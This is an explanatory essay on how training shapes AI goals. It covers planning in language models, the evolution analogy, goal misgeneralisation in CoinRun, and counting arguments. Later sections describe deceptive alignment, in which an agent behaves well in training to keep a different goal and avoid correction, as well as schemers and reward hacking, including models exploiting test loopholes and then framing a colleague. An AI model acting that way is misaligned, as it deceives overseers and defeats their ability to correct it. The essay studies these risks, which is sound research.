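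Even where the hypothesis is right, the result is an unusual optimiser. It minimises prediction error on the examples, so, like a linear programming solver, it has no tendency to influence anything outside the calculation. A single step from zero is also only a weighted sum of earlier answers, which few people would call a search.

### Planned rhymes

A language model writing the second line of a rhyming couplet could improvise until the last word and then look for a rhyme, or it could choose the rhyme first and write towards it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested which method the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model used. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes one of their examples, in which the first line ended in "grab it" and the model ended the second with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the activations associated with "rabbit", the model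 wrote a line that ended in "habit". So the model had represented its last word in advance, and that representation affected what it wrote.

*What's the plan?* (2026) divides such planning into forward planning, in which the model represents the rhyme before needing it, and backward planning, in which the rhyme influences the words that lead up to it. The paper defines implicit planning as requiring both, and reports evidence of it in 23 openly available models with 1 to 32 billion weights.

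*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) confirms only the first part for the Qwen-3 family of models. The researchers weakened the activations for the original rhyming sound at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different one. In models with 8 to 14 billion weights, this changed the rhyme. They then kept the words a model had written before the new rhyme and let it finish the line without interference. It went back to the original rhyme nearly 60 per cent of the time. If the model had chosen those words to prepare for the new rhyme, they should have led to it more often.

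Plans may also be unusually easy to find in rhyming poetry. According to *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), poems are common enough in training data for models to develop distinct features for groups of rhyming words. The researchers looked for similar features for types of computer code and for cooking, but found no usable ones. Models may still plan in those areas in a form that current methods can't detect.

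A target word chosen in advance is a plan in the sense that its representation guides later output. But none of these experiments shows a model scoring several rhymes and picking the best, so they don't establish that the model is an optimiser in the narrow sense.

### Search in written reasoning

One pass through a language model produces only the next piece of text, but the model can use the text it has already written as memory. Models trained to reason at length use this memory to try an option, check it and abandon it if it fails.

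Suppose a model has to combine 3, 7 and 25 to make 68. It might write that (25 + 7) × 3 is 96, note that this is too large, then try 25 × 3 − 7 and find that it works. The text contains the options, the criterion and the result of each check, so the model and its text together meet the narrow definition, even if no single pass through the network contains a search.

Bush and colleagues compare how their Sokoban agent revises its plans with how DeepSeek-R1, a language model that learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning, corrects itself partway through a solution. Base models, which have not had this reinforcement learning, already correct themselves to some extent.

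Not all written reasoning is search. A long multiplication takes many steps but involves no choice between options. The text might also have little influence on the answer, if the answer is effectively fixed before the model starts to write. Researchers can test for this as they test activations, by changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes. Longer reasoning often improves answers, but, as Taufeeque and colleagues point out, it is unclear exactly how language models use the extra computation.

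The user also supplied the criterion in the arithmetic example. If the target had been 96, the same model would have stopped at its first attempt. A search like this is easy to redirect, and it reveals little about what the model would pursue without instructions.

### The wider definition

Flint's definition of an optimising system requires only that the system return to a small target after a disturbance, and some of the editing experiments happen to test this. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced a poor plan on the Sokoban network and then stopped interfering, it usually formed a better plan and followed it. The Qwen-3 models often returned to their original rhyme, but the first line was still in their input, so they may have worked the rhyme out again. The other entries in the last column are based on how the systems work, not on direct tests.

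| System | Searches against a stored criterion? | Returns to a target after a disturbance? |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban network | Partly: it compares routes, but not by an explicit score for their outcomes | Usually |
| Leela's network alone | Not established: it looks ahead, but heuristics can override the result | Yes, against opponents it can beat |
| Small transformer that runs gradient descent | Partly: it reduces a prediction error without comparing separate options | Yes, if enough layers remain |
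| Language model writing a couplet | Not established | Often |
| Language model reasoning in text | Yes, when it tries options and rejects some | Yes, if it detects the error |

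## Does human evolution show that a selected system will not pursue what it was selected for?

Human evolution shows that a selected system can fail to pursue what it was selected for. People descend from organisms that reproduced successfully, yet few people try to have as many descendants as possible. But human evolution is a poor guide to how often the same thing will happen in AI training, because the two processes differ in what they adjust, how often feedback arrives and whether anyone can intervene.

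### The argument and its history

The argument has five steps:

1. Natural selection favoured human ancestors with high inclusive genetic fitness.
2. The brains it produced came to want food, sex, status and love, which in ancestral conditions usually led to surviving offspring.
3. In modern conditions, people can satisfy these desires without raising their fitness, for example by using contraception.
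4. Training a neural network also selects a system by its results on a criterion.
5. A trained system may therefore come to pursue something other than its base objective, and the difference may appear only when circumstances change.

Inclusive genetic fitness also counts relatives' offspring, so an animal can increase it while having fewer offspring of its own. Full siblings share half their genes on average. A bird that gives up one chick of its own so that a full sibling can raise three more increases its inclusive fitness, because 3 × ½ is more than 1.

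The argument grew out of a point biologists make about adaptations. In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, Symons (1990) objected to treating natural selection as a mere difference in numbers of offspring. He argued that to call a trait an adaptation is to claim that its design spread because it worked better than the alternatives. That is a claim about the past, so a trait can be an adaptation even if it no longer helps anyone reproduce.

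Yudkowsky summarised this point in the title *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*. Human taste buds are adapted to an environment of near-starvation, apples and roast rabbit, but people now use them where chocolate is cheap. They eat what tastes good to them, without calculating what would have maximised their ancestors' fitness.

Hubinger and colleagues applied the idea to machine learning in 2019, using the decision not to have children as their example. They considered evolution an analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they based their case on other arguments.

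Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares made a stronger claim in 2022, which Byrnes (2025) quotes in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. They expect that once an AI becomes capable enough to master unfamiliar fields, its abilities will carry over to new situations but its good behaviour will not. Soares calls this transition the "sharp left turn". They argue that failed predictions correct false beliefs, but nothing comparable corrects a goal that merely happened to match the intended one during training.

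In 2025 the two men gave the analogy a chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, the chapter uses evolution to warn people who expect that selecting friendly responses will produce friendly AI.

One of the book's examples is sucralose, a sweetener that satisfies the taste for sugar without supplying energy. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* argues that the example supports the opposite conclusion, because obesity harms fertility and a calorie-free sweetener may therefore improve people's reproductive success where food is plentiful. Whether sucralose counts as a failure depends on whether evolution's "goal" was for people to eat energy-rich food or to have children, and it isn't obvious that evolution had a goal at all.

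### Does evolution have an objective?

In *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, Sotala (2023) rejects the first premise. He argues that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not itself what selection favours.

His example is a breeder who wants paler moths. She starts with 100 moths and breeds from all the pale ones, three quarters of the intermediate ones and half the dark ones. With his figures, each copy of the gene variant for paleness leaves 45 copies in the next generation, while each copy of the variant for darkness leaves 32.5. The variant for paleness is fitter, but the breeder was selecting for colour. Whatever she had selected for would, by definition, have had the highest fitness. *Concepts of fitness and selection* supports this reading. It examines four definitions of fitness and argues that under each,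 fitness can measure the intensity of selection, which is why the basic theory of evolution can do without the word "fitness".

The traits that natural selection favours also keep changing. When soot blackened parts of industrial England, dark peppered moths had better camouflage and became common. Pale moths became the majority again when the pollution fell.

Natural selection doesn't reliably raise a population's average fitness either. Suppose some bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours, which weaken and die. Trunks spread until every plant has one. The plants then shade one another and use energy to grow wood, so they produce less fruit than the original bushes did.

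A commenter on Sotala's essay accepts most of these facts but not his conclusion. The breeder chose a colour and bred moths of that colour, but nobody chose a colour in the wild. Dark moths spread in sooty places because birds missed them, and pale moths spread in clean places for the same reason. Survival and reproduction explain both changes, so it is reasonable to treat them as the selection criterion. The commenter compares this with AlphaGo, which is always rewarded for winning, even though a tactic that beats weak opponents may stop working as the opponents improve.

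The commenter has the stronger argument, although the criterion is looser than a training loss, and a gene meets it by leaving more copies than its rivals in the next generation, whatever happens to the species later. The argument also requires only that certain desires spread because of effects they used to have, and that people keep the desires when the effects disappear, so evolution need not have an objective in any strict sense.

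### Do people still want what selection favoured?

Sotala also thinks the third premise is misleading. The desire for sex was never enough to produce descendants, because a baby needs years of care. People also evolved to want children and to look after them, and most still do. He cites a 2022 study in which only 22 per cent of people neither had children nor wanted any.

Limiting family size is not new either. Sotala quotes anthropological research which found that the Ache, a foraging people in Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, researchers recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births. Foragers have small families because children are a burden on the move, while farmers have large ones because they can put children to work. Sotala suggests that people have always weighed children against other desires according to circumstances, and still do.

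He draws a mildly optimistic conclusion from this. Training an AI to care about human values is like selecting people to care about their offspring, and people have kept caring about their offspring even as their abilities changed enormously.

Defenders of the analogy can accept much of this, because they claim only that old desires now have different results, not that modern people have acquired new basic ones. The evidence on infanticide also helps Sotala less than it seems to. A mother who could carry only one small child may have raised more survivors by not keeping every baby, so small families among foragers may have served fitness well. That explanation doesn't apply to a couple who could comfortably feed five children and choose to have none.

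A more serious weakness in Sotala's optimistic conclusion is that he identifies the selected trait by looking at the result. People turned out to care about their children, so he says selection favoured that. But a developer needs to know beforehand which goal training will produce when several would earn the same score. By Sotala's method, an agent that learned to seek red objects in mazes with red doors was "selected for" seeking red objects, so it counts as pursuing what it was selected for even if its developer wanted it to find doors.

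### Is the size of the human population a success for evolution?

Cannell makes a different objection to the analogy in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023). He points out that humans are more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical great ape species, measured by how many copies of their genes exist. If intelligence had led people to abandon reproduction, the species would have shrunk or died out. He adds that nobody has found the ruins of an earlier species whose intelligence led it to stop reproducing.

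The absence of ruins is weak evidence. No other lineage on Earth is known to have developed advanced technology, so there were no earlier trials in which this kind of failure could have occurred.

Cannell's choice of measure is also open to dispute. A critic in the discussion of his essay replies that selection favours genes that increase their share of the population, not their total number. The two can conflict. Suppose a gene gives its carriers 5 per cent more offspring than other members of the species, but every carrier also does a little harm to everyone. If p is the gene's share of the population, and 1 offspring per adult keeps numbers steady, the averages might be

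carriers: 1.05(1 − 0.5p)

others: 1 − 0.5p

Carriers always leave 5 per cent more offspring than non-carriers, so the gene spreads to the whole population. By then each adult leaves only 0.525 offspring and the species is heading for extinction. Cannell answers that selection also acts between groups and species, which would eventually remove such a gene. That is true, but species die out and split far less often than individuals breed, so selection within species probably accounts for most of the human brain's design.

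The critic and Cannell continue the argument in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023). The critic proposes comparing what people do with what they could do if they were trying to spread their genes. Few men are keen to donate sperm, although it is an easy way to have more offspring, and many couples who could raise children avoid pregnancy. Cannell answers that some people go to extraordinary lengths to spread their genes, including men who have committed crimes to father children through sperm donation. He also says that evolution works through variation, so it is normal in any species for many individuals to fail.

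The critic's test is better for judging what individuals pursue, because it excludes population growth that came about for other reasons. People developed farming and medicine mostly to live better, and populations grew as a result. Byrnes notes that most countries now have birth rates below the roughly 2.1 children per woman needed to keep a population steady. Groups that want more children may come to predominate and reverse the decline, but culture could easily change faster than genes do.

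Cannell still has a point about consequences. Soares (2022), in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, separates two claims that people often conflate. The first is that humans regularly trade fitness off against other things they value. The second is that if an AI valued goodness only in the way humans value fitness, the future would not be particularly good. The human population is not evidence against the first claim, but it is relevant to the second, because creatures that pursue only rough substitutes for fitness have so far done very well by Cannell's measure.

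### Genes build a learner, and the learner acquires the goals

The most important objection is that evolution adjusts genes, and genes don't contain an adult's values. They influence how the brain learns and which experiences it finds rewarding, and values then develop over years of experience. Pope (2023) concludes in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that evolution is the wrong thing to compare with training a network.

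Pope estimates that if a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Nearly everything the brain has learned is lost when a person dies, apart from what culture passes on. But even if only a ten-thousandth of each generation's learning survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as the genes. Pope thinks this explains the sudden growth of human abilities. He expects no similar jump in AI training, because developers already put most of their computation into one large run.

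Separating the two levels also changes what contraception illustrates. A person born today has never lived in the ancestral environment, and her brain has learned from modern experiences since birth. She is therefore more like a fresh training run on different data than a finished model in an unfamiliar setting. The usual account treats her as the finished model, because it says that evolution trained humans in one environment and then deployed them in another.

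| | Natural selection | Learning within a human lifetime | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Which genes are common, and so how brains learn and what they find rewarding | Connections in one brain | Weights of one network |
| What provides the feedback | Survival and reproduction | Failed predictions, and innate rewards such as pleasure and pain | Errors in predicting text, then rewards that developers choose |
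| How often feedback has an effect | Once a generation | About twice a second, on Pope's assumption | At every training step |
| Who can intervene | Nobody, in the wild | Parents, teachers and the learner, but only by changing experiences | Developers, who can change the data and rewards or return to an earlier version |

Pope's objection works against the usual account, but the innate rewards that selection had favoured, such as the pleasure of sweet food, stayed the same when the environment changed to include chocolate. This resembles the situation of a developer whose reward once led to the right behaviour but no longer does.

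Byrnes agrees with Pope that AI training is better compared to a human lifetime. In his version, the genome is like the code that sets up the training, and evolution is at most like an automated search over a few of that code's settings. In his own analogy, a designer called Ev makes humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a powerful ability to learn and innate drives such as an aversion to pain and a liking for sugar. She tests them in Africa, adjusts the design until they reproduce well, and leaves.

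When Ev returns in 2025, her humans still have all the drives she gave them. They also take drugs to suppress the appetite she designed, use hormones to avoid pregnancy, and explore imaginary landscapes on screens. Byrnes argues that she would be surprised by this even though she chose every drive deliberately.

What people learn to pursue during their lifetimes also differs from what their brains reward. Cocaine would strongly stimulate the brain's reward system, but most people who have never tried it don't want it, and many would refuse it because of what it would do to them. Byrnes gives himself as an example. He also thinks that over longer periods culture drifts towards things that trigger innate rewards more directly, such as ice cream, video games and virtual friends.

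Comparing AI training with human learning gives less reason for alarm than comparing it with evolution. Most children grow up to care about other people, although their parents have no access to the reward system in their brains. But human brains come with social instincts, and a language model may have no equivalent. Pope claims only that human learning is a better guide than evolution, and he considers that a very low standard.

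His objection would also be weaker against some other ways of building AI. The recurrent networks that Duan's and Wang's groups trained to learn new tasks had two levels, with a slow process shaping a fast learner. Pope replies that developers have little reason to make the levels as unequal as evolution did. One well-known two-level method used 10 to 40 times as much computation on the fast learner as on the slow process, and later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the fast learning.

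### Can developers correct what evolution could not?

According to Pope, a developer who wanted to repeat evolution's result would have to create a learner whose reward made no reference to human values, give it about a billion times more optimisation than the outer process, and let it run without supervision. Evolution had no alternative to doing this. For instance, it cannot change a child's rewards or experiences when she starts to learn habits that will reduce her fitness, whereas developers can change both for a model in training.

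A breeder is therefore more like a developer than unguided evolution is. A breeder who wants gentle dogs can watch how each generation behaves in new situations and stop breeding from any line whose dogs bite.

Byrnes accepts that supervision makes a large difference, but he doubts it will be enough for systems that keep making discoveries on their own. Ev could not have tested her humans' reaction to ice cream, because nobody had invented it. Likewise, an AI that develops new technology will face choices that did not exist when its developers tested it. They could keep checking its work, but this becomes harder if it works faster than they can follow. Developers who left such a system alone for long periods would be in Ev's position.

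Pope and another researcher, Beren Millidge, are more optimistic, because it is usually easier to judge an outcome than to bring it about. Byrnes illustrates their view with the example of a super-plague, which he has an opinion about making even though he does not know how to make one. A model could likewise learn preferences about things that nobody can yet do, and those preferences might then guide it well beyond its current abilities.

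Another advantage language models have over early humans is that they learn from human writing what people mean by honesty or harm, and training can use those concepts. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not make them aim for it directly. But understanding a goal is different from adopting it, since biologists have understood inclusive fitness for decades and very few of them try to maximise their own.

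Developers also can't correct a difference between goals that never appears in their tests. More varied tests will reveal more differences, so the ability to intervene should make a bad outcome less likely without ruling it out.

### An existence proof or an estimate?

In reply to his commenter, Sotala accepts a weak version of the argument but rejects a strong one. In the weak version, a disposition keeps operating whether or not it still has the effect that made it spread, so a trained system's behaviour might drift an unknown distance from what its developers intended when conditions change. In the strong version, evolution gives good reason to expect the behaviour to become unrecognisable.

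The weak version needs only one example, and humans provide it. They show that selecting systems by a criterion is not enough to make them pursue that criterion. The example survives the objections above, since even Cannell agrees that most people are not consciously trying to maximise their fitness. It doesn't show that what a system pursues must differ from what it was selected for, because a few people, such as the most determined sperm donors, do seem to pursue something close to fitness.

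The strong version claims that this outcome is likely, and human evolution is only one case, which is very little evidence for that. Other organisms don't add much. *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* points out that most living things are more like bacteria or trees than people, but a tree has no goals in the relevant sense, so it counts neither for nor against the claim. Other animals do pursue things, but none could have understood genetic fitness well enough to pursue it.

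For human evolution to indicate how likely an AI is to diverge from what it was trained for, the causes of the human divergence would also have to be present in AI training. Several of the likely causes are missing or much weaker there: human genes got feedback only once a generation, no brain could represent the selection criterion, and nobody was there to notice a problem. Two other likely causes can apply to a trained network. Circumstances changed after selection, and before they changed, more than one set of desires would have served equally well. But a developer can see that both are possible without knowing any biology. For example, if every door in a training maze is red, a network that seeks red things does as well as one that seeks doors, and the difference shows only when the maze changes.

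## What determines the goals that training leaves in a system?

Training rules out goals that would have led to a low score. Inductive bias determines which of the remaining goals a system ends up with. In a maze where every door is red, seeking doors and seeking red things earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't determine which of the two an agent learns.

Hubinger and colleagues, who gave the red-door example, also describe a case in which training can't distinguish between two goals even though the environment shows which one is rewarded. Pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. The reward comes when the lamp lights up, so an observer could work out from the delay that the reward is for the light, not for pressing the button. But training scores only behaviour, and an agent that values pressing the button and an agent that values light will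 both press it as often as they can.

Such an ambiguity can lead to goal misgeneralisation, in which a system remains competent after a distribution shift but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. If an agent instead gets stuck or flails in a new environment, its abilities have failed to carry over.

### Experiments with ambiguous rewards

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. They used video games in which a program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them. In one game, CoinRun, the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored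 it and ran competently to the end of the level.

This failure is hard to see in the agent's success rate. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained on 100,000 ordinary levels got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels where the coin had been moved. But a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, since an agent can run into the coin by accident. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

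Another of Langosco's experiments resembles the red-door maze. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Both choices were consistent with its training, so the preference for colour over shape must have come from the network and the training algorithm.

In a third game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests and needed a key for each one. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chests. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, shown in a corner of the screen.

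Langosco and colleagues also propose a way to tell a misdirected agent from an incompetent one. They compare how well two kinds of explanation account for the agent's path τ. The first treats the path as the pursuit of some goal R and averages over possible goals:

p(τ) = Σ p(τ | R)η(R)

where η(R) is the probability given to each goal beforehand. The second treats the path as the output of a fixed rule with no goal. In a small grid world, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the goal's old location was pursuing a goal, and about 0.07 for an agent that got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. It also concerns behaviour alone, and Langosco's team say that their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

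A little variety in training often fixes the problem. CoinRun agents were much more likely to go for the coin when it was placed randomly in 2 per cent of training levels. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for agents to find it anywhere. But in a maze game where the target was cheese in the top right corner, Langosco's agents kept using location as a guide until the cheese's position in training varied across quite a large region.

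Developers can also automate the search for useful levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does this by training on levels where the agent's regret is high, meaning that its score is far below the best possible. An agent that runs past a coin worth 10 points has a regret of 10, so training would concentrate on such levels. Choosing the levels with the lowest scores instead can fail, because some levels offer hardly any points to any agent and teach it little about coins.

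These methods need training situations in which the intended goal and its rivals lead to different behaviour. Hubinger's team point out that such situations get harder to supply as the intended goal gets more complicated. If training reaches goals with shorter descriptions first, a goal that takes 20 bits to describe has about a million shorter rivals, and one that takes 40 bits has about a trillion. One well-chosen situation can eliminate many rivals at once, but developers would have to find it, either themselves or with a program.

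### Why training often finds a proxy first

A proxy is something that usually coincides with the intended goal, such as the right-hand end of a level. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that depend on simpler features than the intended goal or give more frequent feedback. They suggest that keys gave more frequent feedback because the agent came across them more often than it opened chests.

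Pursuing a proxy also takes less computation than pursuing the intended goal. An agent whose goal is to collect keys needs to work out only how to get them, while one whose goal is to open chests must also work out how many keys it needs. Hubinger's team compare this with a child who cared only about spreading its genes and would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. They suspect that gradual training will usually produce competence at proxies before it produces the intended goal, because the intended goal becomes useful only once the system has more of the abilities needed to pursue it. If they are right, penalising a system for long computations would make it less likely to search, but more likely to pursue a proxy if it did.

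Two parts of one agent can learn different proxies from the same reward. The CoinRun agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which predicted how much reward would follow. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent walk through the wall at the end, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor kept going right and passed through it all 114 times.

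Greater capability doesn't remove the ambiguity about which goal an agent has learned. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) discusses an earlier proof that a robustly capable agent must have learned the true causal structure of its environment, but that proof takes the agent's goal as given. The paper adds a lemma that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may result in goal misgeneralisation. In CoinRun, for example, a false belief about lava would have lost an agent points in training, but a lack of interest in coins did not.

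### Multiple-choice questions with the answer always in the same place

Language models can learn an unintended goal in the same way. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) trained models on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. The reward was accurate, but the models learned to pursue the answer's position. Their behaviour also changed on data outside the training set.

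Training separated the models' written reasoning from the answers they selected. The paper compares this with a 2023 experiment that put the right answer at A in every example in the prompt, without changing the models' weights. Accuracy fell by up to 36 per cent, and the models wrote justifications for A that didn't mention the pattern. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Young, who gave models misleading hints. In 55.4 per cent of the cases where a model followed the hint, it acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its final answer. The reverse happened in only 0.5 per cent of cases. A model's reasoning may therefore reveal more than its answer, but neither reliably shows what the model learned in training.

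### Does a trained agent pursue the reward itself?

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued against the assumption that reinforcement learning produces an agent that pursues reward and would take control of the reward signal if it could. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. An agent rewarded for eating pizza would be a reward optimiser only if it preferred the reward without the pizza to the pizza without the reward.

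Turner's argument depends on what reward does in training. In the simplest policy gradient method, the change in the weights θ after an agent takes action a in situation s is

Δθ = ηr∇ln π(a | s)

where η is the step size, r is the reward and π(a | s) is the probability the agent gave to that action. The reward multiplies the size of the change. If it is positive, training strengthens whatever computation led to the action. The network need not receive r as an input, so nothing in the formula requires it to represent reward, let alone seek it.

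On this view, training is likely to leave a mixture of tendencies, each active in situations like those that strengthened it. The agent in the keys-and-chests game fits this description quite well, since it collected keys almost everywhere and opened chests some of the time.

Turner later added that his essay is about model-free policy gradient methods, such as PPO, in which the agent doesn't plan with a learned model of its environment. *When is reward ever the optimization target* notes that the writer Gwern Branwen disagreed, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. A program that predicts reward and plans to maximise its prediction comes much closer to being a reward optimiser, but its prediction may be wrong in unfamiliar situations, as the CoinRun critic's was.

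Turner's argument shows that reward-seeking isn't automatic, but reward-seeking could still be likely, particularly in language models, which learn a great deal about tests and grading from text. If a model gets more reward when it reasons about what a grader will check, policy gradients will strengthen that reasoning.

The table applies the rival accounts to the red-door agent. Its last row describes an agent that performs well to protect a different goal.

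| What training left in the agent | In a maze with a blue door and a red box | If it could get reward without reaching a door |
|---|---|---|
| The intended goal, reaching doors | Goes to the door | Has no reason to |
| A correlate, reaching red things | Goes to the box | Has no reason to |
| Pursuit of reward | Goes wherever it expects reward | Takes the reward |
| A mixture of tendencies | Depends on which training situations the maze resembles | Does so only if training strengthened something similar |
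| A separate long-term goal | Goes to the door while it expects correction | Does so if that helps its goal |

### Performing well to protect another goal

Hubinger and colleagues call this last possibility deceptive alignment. In their example, training rewards an agent on a small grid for reaching corner A, but the agent has learned the objective of reaching corner B. It plays five rounds, and only the first two are training. If it goes to B in either of those, training changes its objective to A. The agent knows all this and cares about all five rounds. If it goes to B in the first round, it will reach B only once, because it will pursue A from then on. It does better to go to A in both training rounds, since it then keeps its objective and can reach B in the other three.

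The paper gives three conditions for deceptive alignment:

- The system's objective extends across updates to its weights.
- The system can model the fact that training selects it for a base objective, and has some idea what that objective is.
- The system expects the threat of modification to end, either because training stops or because of something it does itself.

All three conditions are necessary in the grid example. An agent that cared only about the current round, or didn't know that training could change it, would go to B immediately. An agent that expected training to last forever would never get to B by behaving well, so it would do better to go there once.

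Behaviour in training can't rule out deceptive alignment, because a deceptively aligned agent and one with the intended goal both do what training rewards. Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022) gives the example of a robot that should put strawberries in a metal bucket. In sunny weather it learns to throw them at the brightest thing nearby, which is the bucket. Its developers then test it at night beside a streetlight. If the robot only follows a learned reflex, it throws strawberries at the streetlight and the developers retrain it. If it is a capable planner that meets the three conditions, it puts them in the bucket, because it expects to be retrained otherwise. Varied tests, which worked well in CoinRun, would expose this planner only if it failed to recognise them as tests.

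Whether training would produce such a system is much less certain. Hubinger and colleagues describe a race between two outcomes as training continues. The base objective may become the system's own objective, or the system may first learn what the base objective is while still pursuing something else. In the second case, it eventually stops making mistakes that training could correct, so its objective stays much the same. A deceptive system has to spend computation looking for opportunities to defect, which is a disadvantage when computation is limited. But it can learn about the base objective from its surroundings instead of storing a full description of it, so a bias towards short descriptions might favour it.

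They call this analysis speculative and admit it is unclear what would encourage an objective that extends across updates. The second condition now looks easier to meet than in 2019, since language models can learn about AI training from text before reinforcement learning begins.

### Counting the goals that fit

Some researchers think that training is likely to produce deceptive alignment, or at least an unintended goal, simply because there are so many unintended goals. *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the general form of this argument. If we draw from a space that contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. Hubinger's team argued in this way in 2019 that when training can't distinguish between many objectives, most learned optimisers that do well in training will have an unintended one.

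In a 2023 report, the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith applied the argument to schemers, AI systems that pretend to share their developers' aims while planning to gain power. A schemer could have many different long-term goals, since performing well in training would serve nearly all of them. A non-schemer needs much more specific motives, so there are more possible schemers than possible non-schemers.

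In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Belrose and Pope objected to this reasoning, partly because a parallel argument would predict that neural networks can't generalise at all. Suppose a network has to sort the 128 possible strings of seven binary digits into two classes, and training shows it the right class for 64 of them. There are 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion, ways to classify the rest, and only one is entirely correct. Counting would lead us to expect the network to do no better than chance on the other strings. In practice, networks often do far better when the true rule is simple, because they are biased towards simplicity.

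The count leaves out how much weight training gives to each goal. If w(g) is the weight that inductive bias gives to goal g, the probability that training produces g is

w(g) ÷ Σw(h)

where the sum covers every goal h that fits the training data. Say that 1,000 goals fit and only one is intended. With equal weights, the intended goal has a probability of 0.1 per cent. Now suppose each extra bit of description halves a goal's weight, the intended goal takes 10 bits, and each of the others takes 25. Its probability rises to 97 per cent. But if just one of the others takes only 5 bits, the probability falls to 3 per cent. The number of goals is the same in all three cases.

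Equal weights are also hard to define, because the number of goals depends on how finely we divide them. "Reach doors" could be one goal, or thousands if we keep making distinctions like wooden versus metal.

Defenders of the argument have conceded that the version that gives every goal equal weight is weak. They still hold that, because so many goals would lead to scheming, the possibility deserves to be taken seriously when nobody knows which goals inductive bias favours. This is reasonable, but evidence about how training behaves could easily outweigh it.

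Another reply is that networks avoid overfitting, or memorising the training data at the expense of new cases, partly because engineers developed methods to prevent it, and nobody has equally reliable methods for goals. More importantly, success on new examples of the same kind doesn't show how a system will behave after a distribution shift. The CoinRun agents did well on levels they had never seen, as long as the coin was in its usual place.

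Those agents are also evidence against naive counting, which assumes that training picks at random among all the goals that fit. Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour in run after run, and it was a fairly obvious proxy for the intended goal. Random selection should have produced an assortment of strange goals across separate runs. Inductive bias made the result predictable, even though it wasn't the one intended.

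In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) agree with one side that vastly more predictors fit a finite set of data than are optimal, and with the other that a model generalises correctly if its inductive bias matches the structure of the world. An image classifier that has learned to associate leaves with insects, for example, may miss an insect on an unusual background. They expect some failures of this kind to persist however large models and datasets become.

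### When cheating on one task spreads to others

In the cases so far, the agent learned the wrong lesson from a correct reward, but the reward itself can also be wrong. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. Getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend is called reward hacking. For example, a programming model might interfere with the tests instead of solving the problem.

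When training rewards a model for cheating, the model could learn a trick for one kind of task, or it could learn that passing the test matters more than doing the work, or that it can ignore rules in general. All three earn the same reward, so the reward alone doesn't determine which one the model learns.

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned reward hacking in the company's own training environments then misbehaved in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce this at the UK AI Security Institute with four openly available models. They trained the models on programming problems with three deliberate loopholes. In one version, they described the loopholes in the prompt and asked the model not to use them. All four models learned to use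 them anyway in most training runs.

In another version, the prompt did not mention the loopholes, but the models had already trained on about 70,000 invented articles, blog posts and papers that described them. Both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The researchers then averaged each model's rate of misconduct over six tests. One run of the smaller Olmo model averaged 12.8 per cent, mostly because it framed a colleague in 65 per cent of trials of one test. Two runs of the larger Olmo model averaged 6.3 and 5.7 per cent.

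Some of this misconduct had causes other than cheating. The smaller model also drifted towards misconduct in a comparison run without loopholes, so its high score is weaker evidence that cheating was responsible. The larger model's increase was statistically significant, but training on the invented documents had already raised its score before any reinforcement learning, whereas Anthropic had found no such effect. Golechha and colleagues conclude that reward hacking appeared more consistently in their experiments than wider misalignment, which was not consistent. What a model learns from being rewarded for cheating therefore seems to depend a good deal on the model and its earlier training.

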